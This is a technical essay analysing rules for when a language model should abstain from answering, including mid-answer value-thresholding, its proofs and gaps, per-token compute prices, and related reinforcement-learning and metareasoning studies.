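A model needs the threshold to follow Chow's rule, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating it in every test question. Under their instruction, the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the penalty scale with λ = t/(1 − t), so r_⊥ equals t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75 it should be 3 points, although the paper gives 2. With a 2-point penalty, a model that is 70% confident would gain on average by answering, even though the instruction is to abstain at or below 75%.

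Some human exams have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE, which explained the scoring in their instructions. They argue that doing the same for language models makes comparisons fairer. If the penalty is hidden, a high penalty favours models that abstain often and a low one favours models that rarely abstain, so the ranking depends on a number the models weren't given. If the question states the threshold, a single model can be best at every setting, and the test is fair even when the thresholds are arbitrary. They recommend adding the instruction to benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench, instead of creating more tests for hallucination.

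The proposal also provides a way to test what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. A model has this property if, for every threshold t, it abstains exactly when its chance of being correct is below t. An evaluator can check this by asking the same questions with different thresholds and comparing accuracy and error rates, without asking the model for a numerical confidence. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring still treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they consider penalties based on real harm impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user.

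Evidence of adoption is clearer for training than for testing. Che and colleagues write that the prescription is spreading through evaluation practice, and cite three works from 2025, including TruthRL, that use such rewards in reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which appeared two months after the proposal, lists eight widely cited benchmarks that still give no credit for expressing uncertainty. All eight were on Kalai and colleagues' list, so this is weak evidence about how much testing has changed since then.

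## When should a model stop in the middle of an answer?

Chow's rule compares r_⊥ with q once, at the prompt. A policy that can abstain at any token must make a similar comparison before each token, often hundreds of times in one answer.

### The Bellman condition

Suppose a policy π† abstains with probability p after some prefix. Its value there is

V(prefix; π†) = p · r_⊥ + (1 − p) · C,

where C is the expected reward if it writes at least one more token. To compute C, take each possible next token, add the reward for that token (zero unless the answer ends there) to the value of the longer prefix, and average the results. As with a decision at the prompt, mixing the two actions doesn't help, so an optimal policy abstains when C is below r_⊥ and continues when C is above it. Davidov and colleagues derive this condition from Bellman's principle of optimality, under which a policy is best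 overall only if it is best from every state it can reach.

A developer can't yet apply the condition, because C depends on the policy's own later abstentions. Just before the fork in the coin problem, C is 0.70 for a policy that never abstains afterwards, so with r_⊥ = 0.72 that policy should abstain. A policy that abstains as soon as "exactly" appears has C = 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.824, so it should continue. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) describes the same circularity for an experimenter who decides after each result whether to run another experiment.

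Working backwards from the end resolves the circularity. At the maximum length, the only moves left are the end token and ⊥, and the policy takes whichever has the higher expected reward. One token earlier, the values of all longer prefixes are known, so the same comparison gives the best decision there, and so on back to the prompt. *Optimal Depth of Neural Networks* (2025) sets out this method, backward induction, for stopping problems in general. For text, it works only in theory, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than a billion prefixes of just two tokens.

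### Value-thresholding

Value-thresholding, the rule that Davidov and colleagues propose, replaces C with the value of the base policy π, the language model without an abstain action. It abstains at the first prefix where

V(prefix; π) < r_⊥,

and otherwise samples the next token from π unchanged. They call the resulting policy a(π). With right-or-wrong rewards and β = 0, it abandons an answer once the chance of ending correct falls below the value of the fallback.

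Planning researchers have long used the same shortcut, which they call rollout. *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024) describes how rollout replaces the unknown best future result with the result of a simple base policy, which is much easier to compute. Here the base policy is "never abstain". *Depth or Description?* (2026) proves that, in finite problems with an option to stop, rollout never does worse than its base policy. The proof requires exact values and doesn't cover hard budgets.

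Value-thresholding, like rollout, improves on a policy but does not necessarily find the best one. Davidov and colleagues state that a(π) satisfies the Bellman condition, but the check in their appendix has a gap. At a prefix where the rule abstains, they set the value after the next token to zero, reasoning that generation has ended. But C is the expected reward if the model does *not* abstain there, so generation usually continues and the model can abstain one token later for the same r_⊥. Just before the fork, with r_⊥ = 0.72, the rule abstains even though C is at least 0.824.

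Value-thresholding, which abandons an answer when V(prefix; π) is below r_⊥, can err only by stopping too early. The best continuation is always worth at least as much as carrying on without ever abstaining, so if the best stopping rule would abandon an answer from the base model, V(prefix; π) is below r_⊥ and value-thresholding abandons it too. Whether to wait longer depends on the cost of tokens, which the objective J leaves out.

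### Never worse than the base model

The main guarantee is a lemma that Davidov and colleagues call value dominance. For every unfinished prefix that the model can reach,

V(prefix; a(π)) ≥ max( r_⊥, V(prefix; π) ).

When a model can abstain, the value of every prefix is at least the fallback reward r_⊥ and at least its value under the base model. In conference slides, Davidov and colleagues give the example of a model that has to halve 24 and has started its calculation by writing "24". The next token is "÷" with probability 0.82, which brings V to 0.95, or "×" with probability 0.18, which brings V to 0.27. The base value before that token is therefore 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.27, or about 0.83. If r_⊥ is 0.5, a(π) abandons the answer after "×", and the value before the token rises to at least 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.5, or about 0.87.

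The proof checks the rule by backward induction. At the last position, a(π) takes the better of abstaining and ending the answer. Now suppose the lemma holds for all prefixes one token longer. If the base value of the current prefix is below r_⊥, a(π) abstains and gets the higher value r_⊥. Otherwise, a(π) samples the next token with the same probabilities as π. Each resulting prefix is worth at least as much under a(π) as under π, so the average is at least as high. The value is strictly higher exactly when π can reach a prefix with a base value below r_⊥.

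The lemma holds for any base model and any β. The proof still works with a KL penalty because a(π) never changes the relative probabilities of ordinary tokens, so every answer it finishes has the same penalty as under π.

Applying the lemma to the empty answer and averaging over prompts gives Proposition 4.2:

J(a(π)) ≥ J(π) and J(a(π)) ≥ r_⊥.

Value-thresholding is thus at least as good as never abstaining and at least as good as always abstaining. With β = 0, a formula from a later proof in the same paper gives the exact size of the improvement over never abstaining:

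J(a(π)) − J(π) = E[ (r_⊥ − V at the stopping point) × 1{the policy abstains} ],

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. In the halving example, counting only the abstentions after "×", the gain is 0.18 × (0.5 − 0.27), or about 0.04.

Almost any model that makes mistakes will gain something from being able to abandon an answer. Once a model has written a wrong answer, such as "The answer is 45", and has only the end token left, V is close to zero. The condition for a strict improvement therefore holds even if the model never reached a low-value prefix before that. So Proposition 4.2 is not evidence that stopping *early* helps, since a model that abandoned only finished wrong answers would also beat its base policy.

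These results assume exact values, which no deployed system has. The formula for the gain applies to any stopping rule, though, so it can also be used to calculate the loss from estimation errors. If estimates are never off by more than 0.05, the model stops only where the true value is below r_⊥ + 0.05, and each abstention loses at most 0.05 compared with continuing. A single large underestimate is more harmful, because the model stops at the first low estimate and may make hundreds of estimates in one answer.

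### Compared with one check at a fixed position

A simpler system checks V just once, before token k, and otherwise lets the model write. Davidov and colleagues call this policy f(π; k). With k = 1 it decides from the prompt alone. To compare it with value-thresholding, let τ be the position at which a(π) would first abstain, and V_{k−1} the base value after k − 1 tokens. Proposition 4.4 is then

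J(a(π)) ≥ J(f(π; k)) − E[ 1{τ < k} · (V_{k−1} − r_⊥)⁺ ].

The superscript plus sign means negative numbers count as zero. The last term, the recovery surplus, covers answers that value-thresholding abandons before position k but whose value would have risen back above r_⊥ by the time of the single check.

In their proof, Davidov and colleagues apply both policies to the same sampled answers. If a(π) has abandoned an answer before position k, it has earned r_⊥, while the fixed check earns the larger of r_⊥ and V_{k−1}. If a(π) hasn't abandoned it, then by the lemma a(π) does at least as well as the fixed check from there on.

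Either method can come out ahead, as an invented example shows. Suppose r_⊥ = 0.3 and the single check comes before token 100. Before the check, value-thresholding abandons 15% of answers, a third of which would have recovered to an average value of 0.6. It therefore loses the recovery surplus, which is 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.015. After the check, it abandons another 10% of answers at an average value of 0.1 and gains 0.10 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.02, which puts it ahead by 0.005 overall. If it had abandoned only 5% after the check, it would have gained 0.01 and finished behind by 0.005.

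With k = 1 the surplus is always zero, because no answer can be abandoned before it starts. Checking V at every token is therefore never worse than checking it only at the prompt (Corollary 4.5). The only assumption needed is that V is exact. For later positions, Corollary 4.6 removes the surplus by assuming that once V drops below r_⊥, it will still be below r_⊥ at position k, whatever the model writes in between.

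That assumption is very strong. A value of 0.2 means that one continuation in five ends with a correct answer, and on those continuations V has to rise to nearly 1 before the end. For a late check, the assumption can hold only if low-value prefixes have almost no chance of success. It is more plausible for a check soon after the mistake. The conclusion in the conference slides, that value-thresholding beats every fixed position, is stronger than what the theorem establishes.

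A model can recover after its chance of success has dropped partway through an answer. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the chance of success token by token for seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. It used one answer per problem and sampled 64 continuations from each position, which took about 2.5 GPU-hours per answer. On a competition problem, the estimate for Qwen3-4B fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. The model then wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic, and the estimate rose to 0.80. With r_⊥ = 0.3, value-thresholding would have abandoned this answer at 0.16, while a single check after the correction would have let it finish. Abandoning at 0.16 was still better on average than continuing to the end with no later chance to stop, because about five in six continuations from that point fail.

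Of the 358 answers in which Ko and colleagues found at least one such sharp drop, 32.4% ended correct. This probably overstates how often models recover from real drops, because it includes correct answers whose value never really fell. Depending on the model, 9% to 48% of the drops came at tokens to which the model had given more than 99% probability. The value before a token averages over all possible next tokens, so a token that is 99% certain can lower the true value by at most 0.01. The smallest drop that Ko and colleagues counted was 0.18, so most of the drops at near-certain tokens must be sampling noise.

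Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, ran a similar analysis on correct answers to hard competition problems. For each of six models, the chance of success rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of these answers. In up to 20%, it stayed close to zero until very late and then shot up, which they attribute mostly to lucky guesses. Within each model family, the larger model had fewer of these late rises, and Qwen3-32B had none. Value-thresholding would abandon correct answers with late rises at almost any r_⊥. The percentages leave out wrong answers, so they don't give the share of low-value prefixes that recover, which a developer would need to estimate the surplus.

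### How much the rule can gain

Proposition 4.9 puts a ceiling on the improvement over never abstaining. It assumes β = 0, right-or-wrong rewards, and a limit L on how much any one token can change the base value. If α is the abstention rate and α₁ is the share of prompts on which the model abstains before writing anything, then

J(a(π)) − J(π) ≤ α₁ · r_⊥ + (α − α₁) · L.

The ceiling follows because the exact gain adds up r_⊥ − V over all abstentions. At the prompt, V can't be below zero, so an abstention there gains at most r_⊥. For a later abstention, V was still at least r_⊥ one token before, so it can now be at most L below r_⊥, and the abstention gains at most L.

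Suppose a model abstains immediately on 10% of prompts and on 30% in all, with r_⊥ = 0.4 and L = 0.05. The gain is then at most

0.10 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

Two thirds of the abstentions happen mid-answer, but they contribute at most a fifth of this ceiling. When V changes gradually, value-thresholding stops an answer just after V has fallen below r_⊥, when continuing would have given almost as much reward as abstaining. Most of the benefit of those abstentions must then come from saving tokens, which J doesn't include.

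The result can also be used to check claims of large gains from stopping mid-answer. If J rises by much more than α₁ · r_⊥, some single tokens must lower V a great deal. The actual gain can be anywhere from zero to the ceiling.

Davidov and colleagues consider a small L plausible for step-by-step reasoning, because models can correct themselves, so a single token doesn't settle the outcome. Measurements by Ko and colleagues suggest otherwise. They found the first sharp drop in each of a set of wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B to grade-school problems, then sampled new continuations from just before and just after the token where it occurred. The model succeeded in 60% of the continuations that started before the token and 23% of those that started after it. These samples were independent of the ones used to find the drops, so selection of noisy readings doesn't explain the difference.

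L has to cover the largest change anywhere, so for this model it is at least about 0.37. The ceiling in the example becomes 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.37 = 0.114. V is never negative, which already limits the gain to at most α · r_⊥ = 0.12, so the proposition adds very little here. It is informative only when L is well below r_⊥. An average limit over the tokens where the model stops would be more useful than a limit over every token it might write.

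(The definition of L in the paper has a small flaw. It also covers the end token, after which V is zero because no reward is left to collect, so a model that finishes a nearly certain answer would have L close to 1. The proof needs the limit only for unfinished prefixes.)

### The optimality theorem

The paper's strongest claim, Proposition 4.7, is that if β = 0 and the base policy π₀* is optimal among all policies without an abstain action, then a(π₀*) is optimal among all policies with one. In a summary for general readers, Davidov and colleagues describe the rule as "optimal under idealized assumptions". But the assumption about the base policy is so strong that mid-answer abstention never occurs under it.

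"All policies" here means every possible assignment of probabilities to next tokens, with no limit on a model's information or computation. For the coin problem, one such policy writes "1,013" and stops. Asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, an optimal policy writes the right date, because that date earns a reward of 1 and the definition doesn't require the policy to have learned it. An optimal policy gives a correct answer to every prompt that has one within the length limit, and it doesn't need to write any intermediate steps first.

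The proof by Davidov and colleagues depends on first showing that, at every prefix the optimal policy can reach, the policy's value equals the best reward still obtainable from there. If it were lower, changing the policy to write the best completion after that prefix would raise J, so the original policy would not have been optimal. As the appendix notes, the value therefore stays constant as the policy writes, because an optimal policy never chooses a token that lowers the best obtainable reward.

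With right-or-wrong rewards, that leaves two kinds of prompt. If a correct answer exists, V stays at 1 throughout the answer and never falls below r_⊥, which is at most 1. If none exists, V is 0 at the start and the policy abstains before writing anything. The theorem therefore covers only policies that abstain at the prompt or not at all. A single check at the prompt, f(π₀*; 1), makes the same decisions and is equally optimal, so the theorem provides no reason to prefer a rule that keeps checking during the answer.

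The conclusion does not hold in general under the weaker assumption that the base policy is the best that a network of a given size can represent. The proof fails at its first step, because a network of that size may be unable to switch to the correct completion after one particular prefix while leaving everything else unchanged. In the coin problem, for example, suppose the model that misreads the question 20% of the time is the best one available. With r_⊥ = 0.72, value-thresholding would still abstain at the prompt, although waiting until after the fork would earn more.

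Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that neither exact values nor an optimal base policy exists in practice, and that abstaining can't improve the answers a model does finish. The base models in their experiments solve 16% and 43% of the olympiad problems, while an optimal policy would solve all of them. They still list the proposition as one that their results support. In those results, value-thresholding beats simpler methods, but that isn't evidence that it is the best possible rule.

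### What holds for an imperfect model

For a fixed, imperfect base model, the best stopping rule is the one backward induction would find, and its decisions don't depend on V(prefix; π) alone. In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) study a related problem with a frozen model. After each step of reasoning, their system either stops and gives its answer or takes a reward penalty for generating more tokens. They prove that, for any factor K, there is a problem in which the best stopping rule gets more than K times the reward of the best fixed threshold, even if the system knows exactly how likely its current answer is to be correct.

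That result doesn't carry over to value-thresholding. The threshold that Ehab and colleagues criticise applies to the answer the model would give if it stopped now, and doesn't account for any improvement from further reasoning. V already includes the effect of further reasoning, though not the option to abstain later.

The lemma also limits how much value-thresholding can lose. Suppose a prompt has success probability q and a rule could foresee which answers would end correct. With β = 0, it would finish those, abandon the rest, and earn q + (1 − q) · r_⊥ on average. No rule that only decides when to abandon the base model's answers can earn more. This amount is at most twice the larger of q and r_⊥. Value-thresholding with exact values earns at least the larger of the two, so it earns at least half of what the best stopping rule would.

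In the coin problem with r_⊥ = 0.72, value-thresholding earns 0.72, and perfect foresight would earn 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.72 = 0.916. The loss can approach half of the perfect-foresight reward only when q and r_⊥ are both small and nearly equal. If the fallback is a reliable expert worth 0.9, value-thresholding earns at least 0.9 on every prompt, and perfect foresight can earn at most 1.

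## How should computation be weighed against information?

Value-thresholding can stop too early, because a few more tokens may show that an answer is going well. Generating those tokens takes time and money, so whether to wait depends on how much information they would add and how much compute they would use. Davidov and colleagues write that r_⊥ controls this trade-off between compute and information. It does affect how many tokens the model writes, but their objective doesn't penalise token use, and that omission changes which stopping rule is best.

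### What a higher abstention reward does

If a sampled answer has a value of 0.60 at the prompt, 0.45 at token 100 and 0.25 at token 300, value-thresholding abandons it at token 300 when r_⊥ = 0.3, at token 100 when r_⊥ = 0.5, and before the first token when r_⊥ = 0.65. Any value below a lower threshold is also below a higher one, so raising r_⊥ stops more answers and stops each of them at the same token or sooner. The model then writes less, but decides on less evidence about how the answer will turn out.

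However, r_⊥ also represents the value of the fallback, and one number can't serve both purposes well. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.4 and a developer sets r_⊥ to 0.5 to save tokens. Value-thresholding then abandons an answer with a value of 0.45, however many more tokens it needs, and loses 0.05 of reward. If the answer needed 20 more tokens, the loss is 0.0025 of reward per token saved. If it needed 2,000, the loss is only 0.000025 per token, which may be worth accepting.

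### Waiting when tokens are free

Because ordinary tokens earn zero and ⊥ always earns r_⊥, J does not depend on the length of an abandoned answer. Davidov and colleagues don't say what this implies for the best time to stop, but readers can infer it from Lemma 4.1, the result that every unfinished prefix is worth at least r_⊥ under value-thresholding.

Suppose V has fallen below r_⊥ and the model writes one more token before applying the rule again. Let e be the probability that this token is the end token, and u the probability that the answer is correct if it ends there. The expected reward from waiting, C, then satisfies

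C ≥ e · u + (1 − e) · r_⊥.

If the answer can't end at the next token, e is zero and C is at least r_⊥, so writing the token is never worse than stopping. The same argument applies to each later token until the end token becomes possible. At that point, a policy with β = 0 can give its probability to ⊥ and still earn at least r_⊥. The model can therefore put off abstaining until just before the end token without losing anything.

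When tokens are free and values are exact, a model usually gains by waiting to decide whether to abstain. Once only the end token remains, the value V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model can submit every correct answer and abstain on every wrong one. Its average reward then equals what it would earn with perfect foresight, which no stopping rule can exceed. The best rule for a fixed base model under these conditions is therefore to check the finished answer, which saves no computation.

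In Appendix B.1, Davidov and colleagues instead conclude that value-thresholding satisfies the Bellman condition. Where the rule abstains, they set the value after one more token to zero. But the condition concerns the reward if the model does *not* abstain at this position, and by their own lemma the value of the longer prefix is at least r_⊥. Replacing zero with this bound makes C at least r_⊥ wherever the answer can't end immediately, so the inequality required for their argument, C < r_⊥, fails there. The guarantee that value-thresholding is never worse than the base model doesn't depend on this appendix, so it still holds.

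### A worked example

Suppose r_⊥ is 0.4 and V is 0.35 at the prompt. After 50 tokens, V will be either 0.65 or 0.05, with equal probability. The system can abstain at the prompt or at token 50, but not later.

Value-thresholding abstains at the prompt and earns 0.40. A model that waits 50 tokens continues on the good branch and abstains on the bad one, which earns

0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.525.

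If the good branch needs 200 further tokens to finish, waiting uses 50 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 tokens on average. Its advantage is 0.125, or about 0.00083 of reward per token. Stopping at the prompt is right only if the penalty per token is higher than that. At that penalty, 1,200 tokens would cancel the reward for a correct answer.

Another chance to abstain makes waiting even more attractive. If the system could also check the finished answer on the good branch, waiting would yield 0.595, and the break-even penalty on computation would rise to 0.0013.

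### The stopping rule with a token price

Let c be the price of a token on the scale where a correct answer earns 1. The value of a prefix under the best stopping rule, W, is then

W(prefix) = max{ r_⊥, E[reward for the next token + W(longer prefix)] − c },

with W equal to zero after the end token. The model should abstain when the second term is below r_⊥. Tokens already written don't appear in the comparison, because the model has paid for them whatever it does next.

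The second term can be split into V − cN + O, where N is the expected number of tokens remaining if the model never abstains, and O is the expected benefit of being able to abandon the answer later, including the tokens that would save. Value-thresholding leaves out both cN and O, so when c is positive it can stop too early, when useful evidence is close, or continue for too long. For example, an answer with V = 0.45 and 1,000 tokens to go is worth only 0.35 at c = 0.0001 if no new evidence will emerge before the end. With r_⊥ = 0.4, the model should abandon it even though V is higher than r_⊥.

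The two rules agree when V is below r_⊥ and low-value answers rarely recover. In the table, V has fallen below 0.4. Writing 50 more tokens will either raise it to 0.65, with 200 tokens left to write, or leave it below 0.4.

| Chance of recovery | Reward gained by waiting | Average tokens used | Price above which stopping is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 150 | 0.00083 |
| 10% | 0.025 | 70 | 0.00036 |
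| 2% | 0.005 | 54 | 0.00009 |

With a computation penalty of 0.0002, value-thresholding makes the right decision only in the last of the three rows. Whether the rule suits a model therefore depends on how often the model corrects answers that have gone wrong, and how many tokens it generates before the correction appears.

### Where the price comes from

One way to set c is to express every outcome in money. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) defines the reward for a query as minus the sum of its dollar cost and the prices of any delay (charged per second), error or abstention. Each price is the amount that would leave the organisation using the model indifferent. The price of an error, for example, is the smallest payment the organisation would accept as compensation for one.

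On the scale from 0 to 1, these prices give r_⊥ = 1 − (price of abstention / price of error), and c is the cost of a token in money and delay, divided by the price of an error. Suppose a token costs $0.00001 to generate and takes 0.02 seconds, and a second of delay costs $0.001, for a total of $0.00003 per token. If an error costs $1 and an abstention $0.60, then r_⊥ is 0.4 and c is 0.00003, so in the worked example the model should wait. For a trivial query on which an error costs $0.03 and an abstention $0.018, r_⊥ is still 0.4, but c is 0.001 and the model should abstain at once, so r_⊥ alone cannot represent the difference between the two cases.

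### The value of a computation

The general theory behind such a rule is older than language models. Rational metareasoning, which Russell and Wefald set out in 1991, treats thinking as a series of actions that cost something and may improve a later decision. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give its central quantity, the value of computation, as

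VOC(c, b) = E[ max_a′ E[U(a′) | b′] − max_a E[U(a) | b] ] − cost(c).

Here c is a computation (not the token price), b is the current belief state, b′ is the belief state after the computation, and U is the utility of an action. An agent should keep thinking while some computation has positive value, and otherwise act. In the worked example, finishing the answer is worth 0.35 at the prompt and abstaining is worth 0.40. After 50 tokens the better action is worth 0.525 on average, so the computation is worth 0.125 minus the price of the tokens. If finishing were instead worth 0.38 on one branch and 0.32 on the other, abstaining would be better on both, and the 50 tokens would add nothing.

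The formula measures only the effect of the next computation, which causes trouble if each token counts as a computation. A single token may leave V almost unchanged, so the rule would stop even when the fiftieth token would settle the question. *Learning to select computations* (2017) instead defines the value of a computation as the improvement from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. *Selecting Computations* (2014) proves that whenever the one-step rule continues, the optimal rule does too. The one-step rule therefore never stops too late, but it may stop too early because the converse can fail.

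*Selecting Computations* also proves that the expected number of computations under an optimal rule is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost per computation. The same reasoning limits how long a model should keep writing. In the worked example, a model with perfect foresight would earn 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.61, which is 0.21 more than it would earn by abstaining at once. At c = 0.0001, an optimal rule therefore uses at most 2,100 tokens on average. As c approaches zero, the limit disappears, which agrees with the result for free tokens.

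De Sabbata and colleagues turn the theory into a training reward. The reward is how much the model's reasoning increases the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to the reasoning's length. They sample four pieces of reasoning per question, fine-tune the model on those with an above-average reward, and repeat. Llama-3.1-8B then used 146 tokens per question with 63.5% accuracy, compared with 215 tokens and 61.9% after similar training that selected only for correct answers. Because the model always has to answer, this training can teach it to reason more briefly but can't teach it to abstain.

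### Stopping to answer

Most systems that penalise tokens stop in order to answer rather than abstain. In OS-Pruner, Ehab and colleagues use a reward of A − λL, where A is the accuracy of the answer the model would give if it stopped now, L is the number of tokens so far, and λ is the penalty per token. They describe λ as the rise in confidence that would justify one more token, and train separate stopping policies with λ ranging from 0 to 0.0002. Even at the highest value, the 150 tokens in the worked example would incur a penalty of 0.03, and waiting would still score higher than abstaining, at 0.495 against 0.40.

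On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Ehab and colleagues' system cut the average reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 3,377 tokens to 1,325, while accuracy went from 77.4% to 78.1%. The penalty per token matters more on harder problems. With a version of the model that had already learned to reason briefly, the selected policy saved 2,353 tokens per problem on the AIME competition but lowered accuracy from 44.4% to 36.9%. If a correct answer counts as 1, that trade is worthwhile only when the penalty per token is above about 0.00003. When the penalty was low, the policy settled into never stopping during training. Ehab and colleagues avoided this by starting with a higher penalty and lowering it in stages.

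Replacing A with the larger of A and r_⊥ would add an abstain option to their formula. The system would then stop when more reasoning was no longer worthwhile, give its current answer if that was good enough, and otherwise abstain.

An alternative to a fixed penalty for computation is to discount the reward. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) multiplies the reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, at each checkpoint the system passes. The reward is 1 if the action chosen after partial reasoning agrees with the one chosen after full reasoning. Stopping later is worthwhile only if the probability of agreement grows by a factor of at least 1/γ per checkpoint. With γ = 0.95, a probability of 0.60 would have to rise to about 0.63 by the next checkpoint. In the worked example, if the discount applies to both answers and abstentions, waiting is worthwhile as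 long as the discount is less than about 8% per 50 tokens.

### Length penalties with an option to give up

Reinforcement learning can train a model to take a per-token penalty into account, but a common form of length penalty is poorly suited to abstention. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a reward of 1 − γ × length for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, however long. If a developer added a fixed r_⊥ to this reward, a model could write 3,000 useless tokens and then abstain without any length penalty. In the worked example, the break-even penalty would nearly double, to about 0.0015, because it would apply only to correct answers.

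*Learning When to Stop* (2025) penalises length only among correct responses, to avoid discouraging effort on difficult inputs. If the model has to answer, penalising the length of wrong answers too gives a quick wrong guess more reward than a long failed attempt. An abstain action with a positive reward weakens the case for exempting wrong answers, because on a prompt with little chance of success the model can get more reward by abstaining quickly than by guessing quickly.

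Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, come closer to testing the combination. They used GRPO to train four models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable questions and questions that lack necessary information. Abstaining counted as correct on the unanswerable questions and as wrong on the rest. One reward used accuracy alone, and another subtracted 0.0001 for each token beyond the first 200 or 512, whether or not the answer was correct. Their own proposal, SURE, penalises the share of the reasoning that comes after the first mention that information is missing.

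| Training reward | Tokens, unanswerable questions | Tokens, answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy minus token price | 243 | 275 | −0.09 |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −0.03 |

All three rewards made the models better at abstaining, but the reward for accuracy alone hardly shortened their reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues present the loss of 0.09 as a defect of the plain length penalty. It is also roughly the loss that the penalty makes worthwhile, since using 780 fewer tokens at 0.0001 each saves 0.078. If the penalty reflects the true value of the computation, the shorter answers are about as good overall as the longer ones. If the computation is worth less, the penalty was too high. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn to abandon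 an answerable question when finding the answer would take too long, because the models received no reward for abstaining on such questions.

GRPO can also distort the per-token penalty. Suppose two sampled answers to a prompt are both wrong, one after 1,000 tokens and the other after 3,000. Their rewards differ only because of length, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 0.0001 or 0.01 per token. On prompts where every attempt fails, any penalty, however small, creates the same pressure to be brief.

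### Giving up to save tokens for other questions

When questions share a token budget, the budget determines how much a token is worth, so no one has to choose a value. Suppose a model has several questions to answer and a fixed number of tokens. If spending 300 tokens on the next question would give a 60% chance of success, that is 0.002 expected successes per token. Spending 200 tokens on the current question for a 30% chance would give only 0.0015, so the model should abstain and move to the next question, even if abstaining earns nothing.

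Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, train a model for this situation. Before each of three problems, the model predicts how many tokens it will need or declares that it will skip the problem. It gets 1 point for a problem if its answer is correct and its prediction was in the right range, so skipping helps only by leaving tokens for later problems. Zhao and colleagues drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation because, they argue, the length of the reasoning is one of the decisions being trained.

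With 512 tokens and the harder problems placed first, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved an average of 0.15 out of three problems before training and 0.93 after training with the full method. Reinforcement learning on correct answers, without predictions or examples of skipping, reached 0.51. With 1,024 tokens, this simpler training did slightly better than the full method (1.15 versus 1.12), so learning what to skip was useful mainly when tokens were scarce. The model skips a problem before starting on it, so these results don't cover giving up midway.

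Models that haven't had such training ration computation poorly. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with visible point values and a single token budget for each exam. The models mostly worked through the problems in the order presented. In the 20-question exams, the number of tokens used on a question had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and only 0.11 with its point value. The five smaller models did substantial work on 40% of the questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23%. Telling the models to plan their allocation spread the tokens more evenly but didn't shift them towards the more valuable questions. Stating a token penalty in the prompt is therefore unlikely to be enough to make models ration well.

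### An abstention reward that changes during the answer

Davidov and colleagues propose, as future work, letting r_⊥ depend on the prompt and the text so far, because a question the model has nearly solved is worth finishing even at moderate confidence. A per-token penalty c achieves much of this without changing r_⊥. If the model expects to learn nothing more before the end, it should stop when V is below r_⊥ + cN, where N is the number of tokens left. With r_⊥ = 0.4 and c = 0.0002, that threshold is 0.60 with 1,000 tokens left and 0.41 with 50. Continuing when V is below 0.4 needs a different justification, such as the chance to check the completed answer.

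The fallback's value can also differ between prompts. In *Re²* (2026), giving up means restarting the same problem, and the reward for restarting is the accuracy of a fresh attempt, estimated from sampled answers with different beginnings. If fresh attempts succeed 60% of the time, the model should continue only when V is above 0.6, but if they succeed 10% of the time, a V of 0.15 is enough. The reward doesn't account for the tokens a restart uses, so in the first case a model with a 58% chance of success would get a higher expected reward by restarting, even if it were 20 tokens from finishing.

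A developer who lowers r_⊥ with each token to penalise computation has to penalise finished answers at the same rate. Suppose abstaining after t tokens earns 0.4 − 0.0002t but a correct answer always earns 1. After 1,500 tokens, abstaining earns only 0.1, so a model with V = 0.15 will finish an answer that is probably wrong. If answers also lose 0.0002 per token, the 1,500 tokens reduce both options by 0.3, and the choice is again between abstaining for 0.4 and continuing for 0.15 minus the penalty on the remaining tokens.

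## How well does stopping mid-answer work in experiments?

The stopping rules need an estimate of V. Ko and colleagues sampled many continuations from each prefix, which is far too slow for this purpose. Davidov and colleagues estimate V with much less computation, using numbers that the language model already computes as it generates text.

### Training a probe to estimate success

At each position, a language model turns the prompt and the prefix into a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. Davidov and colleagues' probe is a two-layer neural network that takes the hidden state from the model's last layer and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

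To train the probe, they let the model finish its answers to a set of questions, grade each answer, and give every position in an answer the same label: 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An answer of 45 to the coin problem gives a label of 0 even to the tokens before the misreading. The probe then minimises the cross-entropy loss, added up over all positions:

ℓ = −r log V̂ − (1 − r) log(1 − V̂),

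where r is the label and V̂ is the probe's estimate.

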